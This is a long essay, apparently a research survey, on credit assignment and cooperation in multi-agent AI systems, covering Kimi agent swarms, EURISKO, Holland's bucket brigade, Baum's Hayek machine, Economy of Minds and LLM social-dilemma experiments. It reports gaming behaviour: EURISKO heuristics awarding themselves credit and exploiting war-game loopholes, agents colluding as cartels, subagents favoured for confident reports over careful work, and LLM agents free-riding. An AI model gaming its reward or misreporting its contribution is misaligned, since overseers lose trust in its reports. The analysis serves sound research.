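Joint training is the more common approach in research. Among the 84 works that Zhang collected, 23 attach the training signal to individual agents and only eight to an orchestrator. *Who Deserves the Reward?* provides the best evidence that subagents have something to learn. In its experiment, a team did best when both the planner and its subagents received individual credit. But the experiment didn't test freezing, because the subagents learned from the shared reward in every version.

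Joint training doesn't prevent serial collapse either, as the neglected search agent in Feng and colleagues' work and the lazy agent in ReMA showed. To counter this, Feng and colleagues rescale each agent's rewards, which has an advantage over Moonshot's approach because it gives agents no new bonus to exploit.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two designs on the same swarm. Freezing the subagents looks safer when they are already competent and the orchestrator mainly divides up the work, as in wide search. It should do worse when subagents need skills that the original model lacks.

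### A body grown from one checkpoint

Subagents copied from one checkpoint resemble the cells of a body grown from a single cell. They start with identical weights, so their relatedness is 1. *SearchSwarm* (2026) goes further with a similar system, in which one model writes both the instructions to subagents and their reports. It treats the whole system as a single agent managing its own context.

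In training, however, freezing the subagents prevents conflict between them, and their similarity matters little. Ten different frozen models would be just as safe in this respect. Nothing a subagent does during training changes how common its weights are in the next round, so every variant has a fitness of 1 and both terms of the Price equation are zero.

Freezing fixes only the subagents' weights, and they still differ in their system prompts and in what they have read during the task. The orchestrator can reuse a subagent by name, so it may assign more tasks to subagents whose prompts seem to work. Since it receives only the final message from each task, this could favour prompts that produce confident reports over those that produce careful work.

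The orchestrator is a little like a germ line, because it is the only part whose changes training preserves. But a gene in the germ line normally spreads only if the body reproduces, whereas the orchestrator could receive its bonuses even when the task failed. Unlike a germ line, the orchestrator also directs the other parts. And a germ line supplies the cells of the next body, whereas the subagents training with the orchestrator did not receive its new weights.

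Any habits the orchestrator learned from the bonuses may later appear in its subagents too. Moonshot released a single trained checkpoint, and *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, so after training the orchestrator and its subagents apparently use the same trained weights.

Subagents copied from one checkpoint also share its flaws. Suppose the orchestrator asks three subagents to check a claim and accepts the majority verdict, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they all make the same mistakes because of a flaw in the checkpoint, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, no better than a single subagent, and a unanimous verdict would look more reliable than it is.

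Moonshot AI argues that a swarm can avoid groupthink by having independent agents reach different conclusions and then reconciling them. In its example, subagents review a product plan as a product manager, a sceptical investor and a head of customer success. Separate contexts stop the reviewers from swaying one another, and different roles may direct attention to different problems, but neither gives the reviewers knowledge that their shared checkpoint lacks. A body that starts with a harmful mutation loses out to other bodies, but a flawed checkpoint stays in use until the developer notices the flaw and replaces it.

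### Larger and mixed swarms

Moonshot AI's April 2026 model, announced in *Kimi K2.6*, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Its swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp, against 83.2% for a single agent that could discard its history, which is about the same advantage as with K2.5. On WideSearch, a single K2.6 agent scored 80.8%, more than the K2.5 swarm, although it had help managing its context that the single K2.5 agent did not.

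It is less clear whether the subagents are still frozen in training. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's, and the announcement doesn't mention freezing. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a much larger model and gave an example in which more than 20 subagents analysed gravitational-wave data together, but didn't describe how the swarm was trained. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), covers reinforcement learning but doesn't mention subagents. An undated help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, says the swarm now runs on K3 and that only the orchestrator is trained. Much of its text, including the BrowseComp scores, matches the K2.6 version, so the page is weak evidence about K3.

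K2.6 also came with a preview of Claw Groups, which people can join themselves or add agents to. The agents can run on any model and keep their own tools, skills and memories. K2.6 coordinates the group and gives each task to the agent whose skills seem to fit it best.

This removes both protections that the original swarm had. The agents no longer come from one checkpoint, so they should share fewer flaws, but they may have been trained for different ends. Their memories also persist, so an agent can carry what it learned in one task into the next, including ways of getting chosen. Moonshot hasn't reported any such behaviour. The coordinator reassigns a task when an agent fails or stalls, but only when it detects the problem, so an agent that returns plausible but poor work would not be replaced.

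## Programs and language models organised as a market

When agents compete to be chosen, as they can in Claw Groups, each one does best by improving its own record. A developer can try to make that record match what the agent contributes, for example by organising the agents as a market. The agents pay for the right to act, earn money when their work proves useful, and drop out when they run out of money. An early program without a market shows what can happen when components can award themselves credit.

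### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University to discover new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. It applied heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". Heuristics could create, change and judge other heuristics, and each had a numerical worth. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* in 1983 that one of the first heuristics the program created quickly rose to a worth of 999, about the highest possible. It did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO produced a valuable conjecture.

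This was hard to prevent, because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code on a level that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) describe such heuristics as parasites, because a heuristic's worth determined how much computing time it received. They point out that a protected level solves the problem only if it contains everything that assigns worth, and then a large part of the program can no longer improve. If some judges stay outside the protected level, a heuristic can gain by passing resources back to a judge that rates it highly. This makes that judge more influential, and the two can prosper together without discovering anything.

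Their remedy was a currency that heuristics couldn't create but would have to spend on computing time and each other's services. Heuristics that only rewarded each other would run out of money, since new money could come only from outside their group.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland had already used payments between rules in his classifier systems, which are collections of simple condition-action rules that learn from occasional rewards. A reward often arrives only after a long series of actions, so the system needs a way to credit the rules that acted early. In Holland's method, the bucket brigade, each rule pays the one that acted before it, and the last rule receives the reward.

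Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order. Each starts with 100 units of money and bids 10% of what it has. A pays its bid to the system, B pays A, C pays B, and C then receives a reward of 50.

| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First success | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Second success | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| Third success | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Many successes | 500 | 500 | 500 |

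C gains first, and its higher bids then enrich B, whose higher bids enrich A. Eventually each rule has 500 units and bids 50, the full value of the reward. Credit moves back only one step per success, so in a chain of ten rules the first rule would gain nothing until the tenth success.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that classifier systems never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems, and they blame how the systems assigned credit. Many rules could be active at once, and those active when a reward arrived usually shared it. Suppose four rules share a reward of 100, and a fifth becomes active in time to take an equal share. If its action reduces the chance of success from 100% to 80%, then on average it still earns 16, while the total reward falls by 20. The fifth rule profits by defecting, and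 the bucket brigade then passes money back to whichever rules helped it act.

### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s Eric Baum designed a stricter market, which he named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Each agent in the Hayek machine is a small computer program with some money. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, every agent simulates what it would do in the current situation and bids according to the state it would reach. The highest bidder pays the winner of the previous auction, carries out its actions, and collects any reward from the world as well as the next winning bid:

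profit = reward + next winning bid − own bid

The combined profit of all the agents that act on one problem is the total reward minus the first bid. Every other bid cancels out because one agent pays it to another, so the agents as a group can make money only from the world.

The market has two rules. The first is that money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. The second is that property rights are secure, meaning everything has an owner who can refuse to sell. The winner of an auction in effect owns the whole world until the next sale. It can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, at no cost, because it would be paying itself.

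An agent with enough money creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it some starting capital, and receives about a tenth of the copy's profits. When an agent's money falls below its starting capital, the system removes the agent and returns the remaining money to its creator.

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) describes a market intended to admit a new agent only if it is worth more than its direct competitors. Suppose the best existing agents succeed 80% of the time, success earns 100, and competition has raised the price of acting to 80. A new agent that succeeds 90% of the time can bid 81 and make an average profit of 9, while the system's average earnings rise by 10. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would have to bid more than 80 to act, so it would lose more than 10 on average.

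This works only once prices have risen to match the value of acting. If the price were still 50, an exact copy of an existing agent could bid 51 and make 29 each time without improving anything. Once prices match value, an established agent makes almost no profit, even if the system depends on it heavily. Profit in the Hayek machine therefore measures improvement over the competition, much as a difference reward measures what a team would lose without one member.

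### Blocks World, with the rules and without them

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template. The agents have to copy it onto the second stack by moving one block at a time among the other three, and then declare that they have finished. They receive a reward only if the copy is correct.

The market developed a division of labour. A few agents specialised in clearing wrong blocks off the second stack, about a thousand in adding correct ones, and others in declaring the puzzle finished. After learning, the agents solved virtually all puzzles with 100-block templates and, in the best run, almost 90% of those with 200. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single puzzle. The best rival method, a neural network, managed eight blocks on an easier version in which the researchers declared the puzzle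 finished for it.

Both results relied on a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the market still solved puzzles of about 50 blocks in some runs, while the neural network solved puzzles of four blocks. The market did less well on Rubik's Cube, where it unscrambled about half the cube and then stopped improving.

When the researchers relaxed the market's rules so that agents could create money, the agents learned to do that and left the hard puzzles unsolved. When a tax on computing time drained money too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random programs. The tax had to stay below 0.001% per instruction.

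To weaken property rights, Baum and Durdanovic chose each winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as in some classifier systems. An owner can then lose something valuable to a low bid. Suppose the current situation is worth 80 to its owner, who bids 80 to keep it, and another agent bids 5. The second agent wins about 6% of the time. It can then ruin the situation so badly that the next agent will pay only 10, and still make a profit of 5. The original owner has received 5 for something worth 80.

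These runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. Bad incentives may not explain the whole gap between six blocks and 200, because random choice causes mistakes even when the incentives are good. If the right agent won 95% of the auctions, a puzzle that took 100 auctions would be free of mistakes only 0.6% of the time. Choosing winners at random during learning and by highest bid during testing would have helped to separate the two effects.

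Even with secure property rights, a market can't support every useful arrangement of agents. If no reward arrives between one agent's turn and the next, the first agent stays solvent only if the second usually bids more than it did. A programmer might give an emergency rule a high bid of 90 so that it acts before routine ones, but if a routine rule then bids 40, the emergency rule loses 50 each time it acts. According to Baum and Durdanovic, this problem is why the first Hayek machine, whose agents were simple rules, solved large puzzles only when it was also rewarded for partial progress.

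### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies Baum's scheme to language models. All the agents run on the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and money. One prompt, the trigger, determines whether the agent should act in the current situation, and another contains its instructions for acting. Among the agents whose triggers fire, the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward.

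Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system removes those that have run out of money. The richest agents produce new agents with slightly changed versions of their own prompts, and the poorest or bankrupt ones produce new agents with versions meant to correct their mistakes.

The system permanently sets an agent's bid when the agent's trigger first fires. It places the bid slightly above the highest competing one, so every newcomer gets at least one chance to act. An agent that bids too much loses money and disappears. If its bid is below what the work is worth, it makes a profit, and its offspring enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues also tried a single bid for all agents, bids proportional to wealth, and bids set by the language model, but fixed bids worked best. They note Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles.

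The researchers tested the system on five kinds of task, mostly with agents that couldn't do the whole job alone. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers could write only about 128 tokens at a time. In financial research, each agent had one of four tools. In the table, lower numbers are better for chip design and data transfer.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
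| Maths, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | 44.3% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% in the main run, 52.5% on average | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent, 50.0% for agents that debate |
| Scientific research | 20.0% at best, 8.5% on average | 5.0% at best, 1.8% on average, for agents that improve by sharing experience |
| Chip design (energy × delay) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
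| Data transfer (cost) | 657 at best, 673 on average | 930 for a program that evolves code |

Qi and colleagues emphasise the rise in the maths score from 15.9% to 57.0%, but on average the Llama economy did worse than a single unrestricted agent. The financial test had only 20 questions, so the lead of 60% over 50% amounts to two questions. The data transfer result is more convincing, because the average attempt also clearly beat the rival method and took 30 rounds instead of 300.

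The next question is how much of the benefit comes from the market. On the financial questions, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by less than one question on average, while removing either source of new prompts lowered it by several. Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from rewriting prompts. The market may still help by identifying which prompts to copy and which to correct, but the comparison doesn't test this. One could test it with a version that rewrites prompts in the same way but divides each reward equally among the agents that acted. In the maths experiments, changing the size of the rent or the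 reward lowered average accuracy by only two to five percentage points.

Selection is clearest in the science experiment, where nine of the 11 successful episodes depended on descendants of a single executor. Its original prompt gave four general instructions, such as to show the algebra and check the units. After five generations, the prompt had eight instructions, including to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. The descendants did checks that had previously required a separate verifier, and the auctions brought in other agents less often.

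To test whether one very capable agent would take over, Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with all four tools to the financial economy. It multiplied briefly but soon shrank back to a single agent, while some specialists grew to five to eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled with broad advice, and the specialists' prompts had become more precise.

### Does profit equal contribution?

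*Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an announcement from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where some of the researchers work, describes the agents as earning or losing money "based on their contributions". Qi and colleagues prove something close to this, namely that the highest surviving bid in a given situation approaches the value of acting there over time, to within the small premium that newcomers add.

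The proof assumes that the same situations keep recurring, that an agent's average payoff doesn't change over time, and that a nearly ideal agent has some chance of appearing. The second assumption is doubtful, because an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, which changes as the population evolves. A further result, that payments match each agent's contribution, assumes that prices are accurate, so that the next bid already reflects the value of the work done so far. A sceptic would mainly doubt this assumption.

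Fixed bids make accurate prices harder to achieve. Suppose one agent does a calculation and another pays 50 for the right to submit the answer, which earns 100 if it is correct. If the calculation is right 80% of the time, the submitting agent makes an average profit of 30. If a careless version of the first agent takes over and is right only 30% of the time, it still receives 50 for each calculation, but the submitting agent loses 20 on average and eventually goes bankrupt, although its own work hasn't changed. The careless agent loses income only if the bankrupt agent's replacement has a trigger that can recognise poor calculations, or if nobody buys them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the prices are coarse, since each bid averages over all the occasions on which an agent acts. Agents in the later Hayek machine could adjust their bids to the state of the puzzle, so they were less exposed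 to this problem.

Miller and Drexler expected fraud in any such market. They proposed unforgeable trademarks, so that buyers could avoid sellers that had cheated them and warn other buyers. Economy of Minds has no reputation system of this kind.

Economy of Minds doesn't fully conserve money either. Its training procedure gives newcomers starting money without deducting it from their parents, whereas a creator in the Hayek machine pays its offspring's starting capital. A newcomer that bids too much can therefore enrich other agents with money that didn't come from rewards. To limit this, the system removes any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restores the other agents' earlier balances and runs the task again.

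Payments pass back along the chain of agents that worked on one task, so the market can't charge an agent for harm that appears later. In the data-transfer experiment, each episode started from the last program that had passed its checks, whatever its score. An agent could therefore earn money from an edit that helped immediately but made the program harder to improve. The loss would fall on the agents that worked on it in later episodes.

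**Collusion.** Suppose only two agents can submit answers, and a correct answer earns 100. If they compete, they bid up the price of a finished calculation towards 100. If they agree to bid only 10, whichever one buys the calculation makes 90. An agent that paid 30 for the chance to do the calculation then loses 20 each time it sells one, and goes bankrupt even though its work was worth nearly 100. In Economy of Minds, newcomers would break up this cartel by bidding slightly more, but only if they could submit answers too.

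Qi and colleagues show that payments inside a cartel cancel out, so its survival depends on its dealings with outsiders. Bankruptcy is sure to eliminate the cartel only if every subgroup that might survive loses money to outsiders. Otherwise, the cartel may last or even become a monopoly. Conserving money stops the kind of conspiracy Miller and Drexler feared in EURISKO, where heuristics could create worth for each other from nothing, but it doesn't stop agents from working together to overcharge or underpay outsiders. Selection then acts on the cartel as a unit, at a level between the component and the whole. This part of the analysis is theoretical, and the experiments didn't introduce colluding agents.

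Even with perfect prices, a market can go wrong if the outside reward is wrong, because prices only pass that reward back to the agents. If a grader accepts answers that merely look right, the agents that write them get rich, and so do the agents that set them up. EURISKO shows how well a search can exploit a flawed measure. It designed fleets that won a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely by finding loopholes. One rule reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to keep the ship fighting. This was a success for Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but he thought the designs had little application to real navies. If a market exploited its reward in the same way, its parts would not be in conflict with the whole, and the problem would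 be how the whole was scored.

### Why nature rarely pays by contribution

Miller and Drexler compare markets with ecosystems to show that conserving resources is not enough to make self-interest productive. Ecosystems, like markets, conserve what their members compete for. Animals can't create energy or matter, but they can take both from each other by force, because nothing in nature guarantees property rights. Predators and prey therefore devote much of their resources to attack and defence. Trees put much of their energy into trunks that lift their leaves above their neighbours'. Low plants that cooperated could catch the same light and store that energy as sugar or starch.

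Honeybee colonies keep their parts aligned with the whole mainly by policing, and animal bodies do so mainly by starting from a single cell and keeping a separate germ line. None of these mechanisms requires measuring what a part contributed. Exceptions include hosts that favour helpful symbionts.

A market does need that measurement, at least indirectly, because it lets its members compete and relies on prices to direct the competition. In the terms of the Price equation, a single economy is one group, so all selection in it is within-group. If its prices are wrong, no rival economy can outcompete it. A developer could create rivals by running several economies side by side and copying the one that performs best as a whole, which would remove any that a cartel or careless agents had taken over. The 13-point gap between the best and average Llama runs suggests there would be plenty of variation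 for such selection to act on.

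## Populations of language-model agents: copying, group size and punishment

A developer who runs a market of agents can change its rules or shut it down. Nobody has that control when thousands of people each run their own AI assistant and the assistants share a resource, such as an online service that slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. Selection can still act on the assistants, because people copy whatever seems to work for others.

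### Hundreds of agents in three dilemmas

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who copy each other in this way. Each user chooses a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either collective or selfish. The resulting agents play games of 20 rounds, in which each agent either cooperates or defects and sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round. There are three games:

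- In the public goods game, cooperating means giving up 1 point, which the game doubles and shares equally among the group.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group gives up 1 point each.
- In the common pool game, agents harvest a shared stock. If all of them hold back, half of the stock remains and grows back fully. If all of them harvest heavily in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

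For each game, the researchers asked every language model for 512 strategies of each attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The model then turned each strategy into a short program that chooses the moves in the model's place.

In each generation, every user plays at least four games in random groups and then compares rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, with one other random user. The chance of copying that user's model and attitude is

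1 / (1 + e^(own reward − other user's reward))

The chance of copying is 50% if the two users did equally well, 55% if the other user is ahead by 0.2, and at most 73%. A user who copies another adopts that user's model and attitude but receives a new strategy of the same type. Occasionally, a user's model or attitude changes at random. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare in the table is the total reward, scaled from 0% (lowest possible) to 100% (highest possible).

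| Game | Collective prompts, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective prompts, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If attitude had no effect on copying, random changes would keep each attitude at about 50% on average. Collective prompts ended above 50% only in the common pool game with groups of four. In the other five cases, selection worked against them, though more weakly in the smaller groups.

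### Group size and variance between groups

Small groups formed at random vary more in composition than large ones. If half of all users choose a collective prompt, the share of collective prompts in a group has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for groups of four, but only about 6 for groups of 64. One in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective agents, while a group of 64 practically never does. Willis and colleagues think this variation probably explains their result. All-collective groups may do so well that their prompts are worth copying, even if selfish agents do better in mixed groups.

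Even with this variance, however, agents that always contributed would lose to selfish ones in groups of four or 64. An agent that contributes 1 point to the public good gets back 2/n points in a group of n, which is 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. Relatedness in random groups of four is 1/4, counting the actor as a member, so under Hamilton's rule the benefit is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, less than the cost of 1.

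Cooperative agents can do better if they respond to each other. Suppose each collective agent contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the round before. (Gemini's collective strategies come close to this on average.) Selfish agents never contribute. Four collective agents earn 2 points each per round, or 40 in total. In any mixed group, cooperation ends after the first round and everyone earns around 20, with collective agents slightly behind. If p is the share of collective agents in the population, their average advantage is

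groups of 4: 19p³ − 0.50

groups of 64: 19p⁶³ − 0.97

With groups of four, the advantage is positive once collective agents make up about 30% of the population, but with groups of 64 the threshold is about 95%. Below those levels, groups of only collective agents are too rare to offset the losses in mixed groups.

Willis and colleagues reasoned that playing more games per generation would average out the lucky groupings that selection between groups needs. But when they raised the number of games from four to 16, the share of collective prompts stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common pool game. The example shows how this result can be consistent with group selection, because its collective agents have an advantage in average reward, which doesn't depend on how many games they play.

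The researchers kept the multiplier at 2 for every group size, so changing the group size changed the return on contributing as well as the variance. A contributor in a group of 64 gets back one sixteenth as much as in a group of four, and this alone makes contributing less attractive. Keeping the return per head constant would have helped to separate the two effects.

The labels "collective" and "selfish" can also be misleading. In the common pool game with groups of four, Gemini agents made up 84% of the final population, split almost evenly between collective and selfish prompts. Gemini's selfish strategies manage the shared stock well in small groups. When the researchers made copying four times as sensitive to differences in reward, the share of collective prompts fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94% because selfish Gemini agents had taken over. Someone who monitored only the prompts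 would have concluded that cooperation was collapsing, even though the stock was in better condition than before.

### Strategies passed down ten generations

In an earlier experiment, agents passed on the strategies themselves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which a donor can give up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents never meet the same partner again, so the recipient can't return the favour. But the donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

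After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write modified versions for themselves, and the cycle continues for ten generations. All the agents in a run use the same language model.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although two of its five runs failed. They didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, where several runs improved and then crashed, and they declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. In the failed Claude runs, agents gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a certain level of initial generosity to avoid ending in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

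Each run had only one society, so selection acted only within a group. Cooperation can still increase under such selection if donors give more to agents that have been generous, because generosity then benefits the giver. The best run of each model provides some evidence of this. More generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the Claude run but in only two of the GPT-4o run.

Cooperation could also have risen without selection. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors' strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. The Price equation combines such a bias with within-group selection, so we can't tell from the rise in cooperation which of them caused it. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias. Choosing the survivors at random in some runs would have revealed it.

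*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a different system prompt, answered arithmetic questions and earned 100 units per answer. In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, there was no fine but each token cost 1 unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which agents' prompts to copy.

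| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise in accuracy without selection wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it was half as large as the rise under fines. Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. When agents were charged per token, selection was strong enough to reverse any such tendency. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder, and late prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

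No agent could have planned this, because the researchers never told the agents how the market rewarded them or how well they had done. The market did not reward wrong answers either. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate and used more tokens (the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82), so selection against token use also reduced accuracy. Much the same happened to commercial hens that breeders selected only for laying.

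### Paying to punish free riders

Worker bees keep each other from reproducing by eating each other's eggs, which takes little effort. Punishment among people often demands more of the punisher, and experiments on cooperation usually make the punisher pay for it. People can then free ride a second time by leaving the punishment to others, because everyone benefits when a free rider starts to contribute, but only the punisher bears the burden.

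In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would pay to sanction one another. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each receiving 20 tokens per round. At the start of each round, they chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the first group could spend a token from a separate allowance to take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1 token. They kept any allowance they didn't spend, so each sanction reduced their own earnings. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round. The table also includes human results from the study on which the researchers based their game.

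| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than Llama and GPT-4o, and two of them free-rode in most rounds, although the figures for o1-preview come from a single run. Reasoning didn't always produce free riding, since o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode and contributed a moderate amount.

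Reasoning looks less important in newer models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models almost always defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned. However, the researchers had instructed the models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal.

Punishment can't be what kept Llama and GPT-4o cooperative, since they hardly used it. Vallinder and Hughes found something similar when they let donors give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude societies became considerably richer with this option, yet Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four of some 7,200 across the five runs. The prompt's warning that others might punish could have made agents more generous, or the runs with punishment may have started better. Gemini agents punished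 in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option.

Later experiments with smaller models are discouraging. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of what agents had available. Contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment (a correlation of −0.84) and didn't change in the two that never punished.

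The correlation doesn't show which came first, because falling contributions could also provoke punishment. Most of these models also contributed more over time when they could not punish, so there was often little free riding to deter. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. An agent's tendency to punish was almost unrelated to whether it had been punished in the previous round.

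### Who pays, and what mistakes cost

Under Bin Tareaf's rules, each agent has 20 points per round, and every point contributed gives 0.4 points to each of the four members. A free rider that keeps all 20 points ends up 12 points better off than if it had contributed them. A punisher can cancel this gain by spending 4 points, since each point takes 3 from the target. If the free rider then starts to contribute, the punisher receives 8 points per round and soon recovers the points it spent. But the other two members also receive 8 points without spending anything on punishment, so each agent does best if someone else punishes.

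Relatedness doesn't help much here, since policing at a fixed cost can't spread among near-strangers in Frank's model.

If the punisher mistakenly targets a full contributor, the target loses 12 points and the punisher loses 4. The group loses 16 points, more than the 12 that a full contribution adds. The target may also stop contributing if it concludes that doing so doesn't protect it. Penalising members for punishing defectors can do even more harm. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) uses a mathematical model without language models, in which an institution that imposed such penalties drove cooperation almost to zero. The penalised members also cooperate, so the penalties weaken both cooperation and its enforcement.

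In an experiment with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that traded goods, letting agents pay to punish worked worse than having no formal mechanism. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) told each agent to care only about its own benefit and let agents cheat their trading partners. After 50, 100 and 150 rounds, they added programs that always cheated. Over 200 rounds, honest agents gained an average of 685 units when they could pay to punish, compared with 1,209 when they had no formal mechanism and could only talk to each other.

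Ng and Shen blame the poor results with sanctions on agents that left the punishing to others. That may explain why sanctions failed to help, but not why agents did much worse with sanctions than without them. If nobody had punished, the two conditions should have given similar results. Agents with sanctions were already far behind (189 against 318) in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived, so they may have been harming each other. Each condition had only one run, though, so chance could account for part of the gap.

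One way around the problem is to have someone other than the members enforce the rules. Language models seem to choose this when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and agreed on rules in 30 runs. They never proposed that members punish each other at a loss to themselves, and always left enforcement of penalties to the simulation or an overseer. An evolutionary search over rules did produce one that required agents to punish at a loss.

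An enforcer inside the group also needs to be checked. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a public goods game in which one agent, the leader, uses a budget that refills every round to fine the others. The leader pays nothing to punish, which solves the problem of cost, but nobody can fine the leader, so it can still gain by free riding.

### Graduated sanctions

An enforcer can reduce the harm from mistakes by starting with a warning and increasing the penalty for repeated offences. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found such graduated sanctions among the rules of communities that had long managed shared resources successfully. Michael Harré (2025) has applied the idea to institutions that include AI agents.

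A small example shows what such a scheme has to assume. Suppose that free riding again gains 12 points per round. A monitor flags 90% of free riders each round, but also 10% of contributors. If every flag brings a fine, the fine must be at least 15 points to remove the gain:

(0.90 − 0.10) × 15 = 12

Contributors then lose an average of 1.5 points per round to mistaken fines. Suppose instead that the first flag brings only a warning, and an agent is fined only when the monitor flags it in two consecutive rounds. The monitor does this to constant free riders 81% of the time and to contributors 1% of the time. The same 15-point fine still deters free riding, because free riders lose an average of 12 points per round more than contributors do in fines ((0.81 − 0.01) × 15 = 12), but contributors now lose only 0.15 points per round to mistaken fines.

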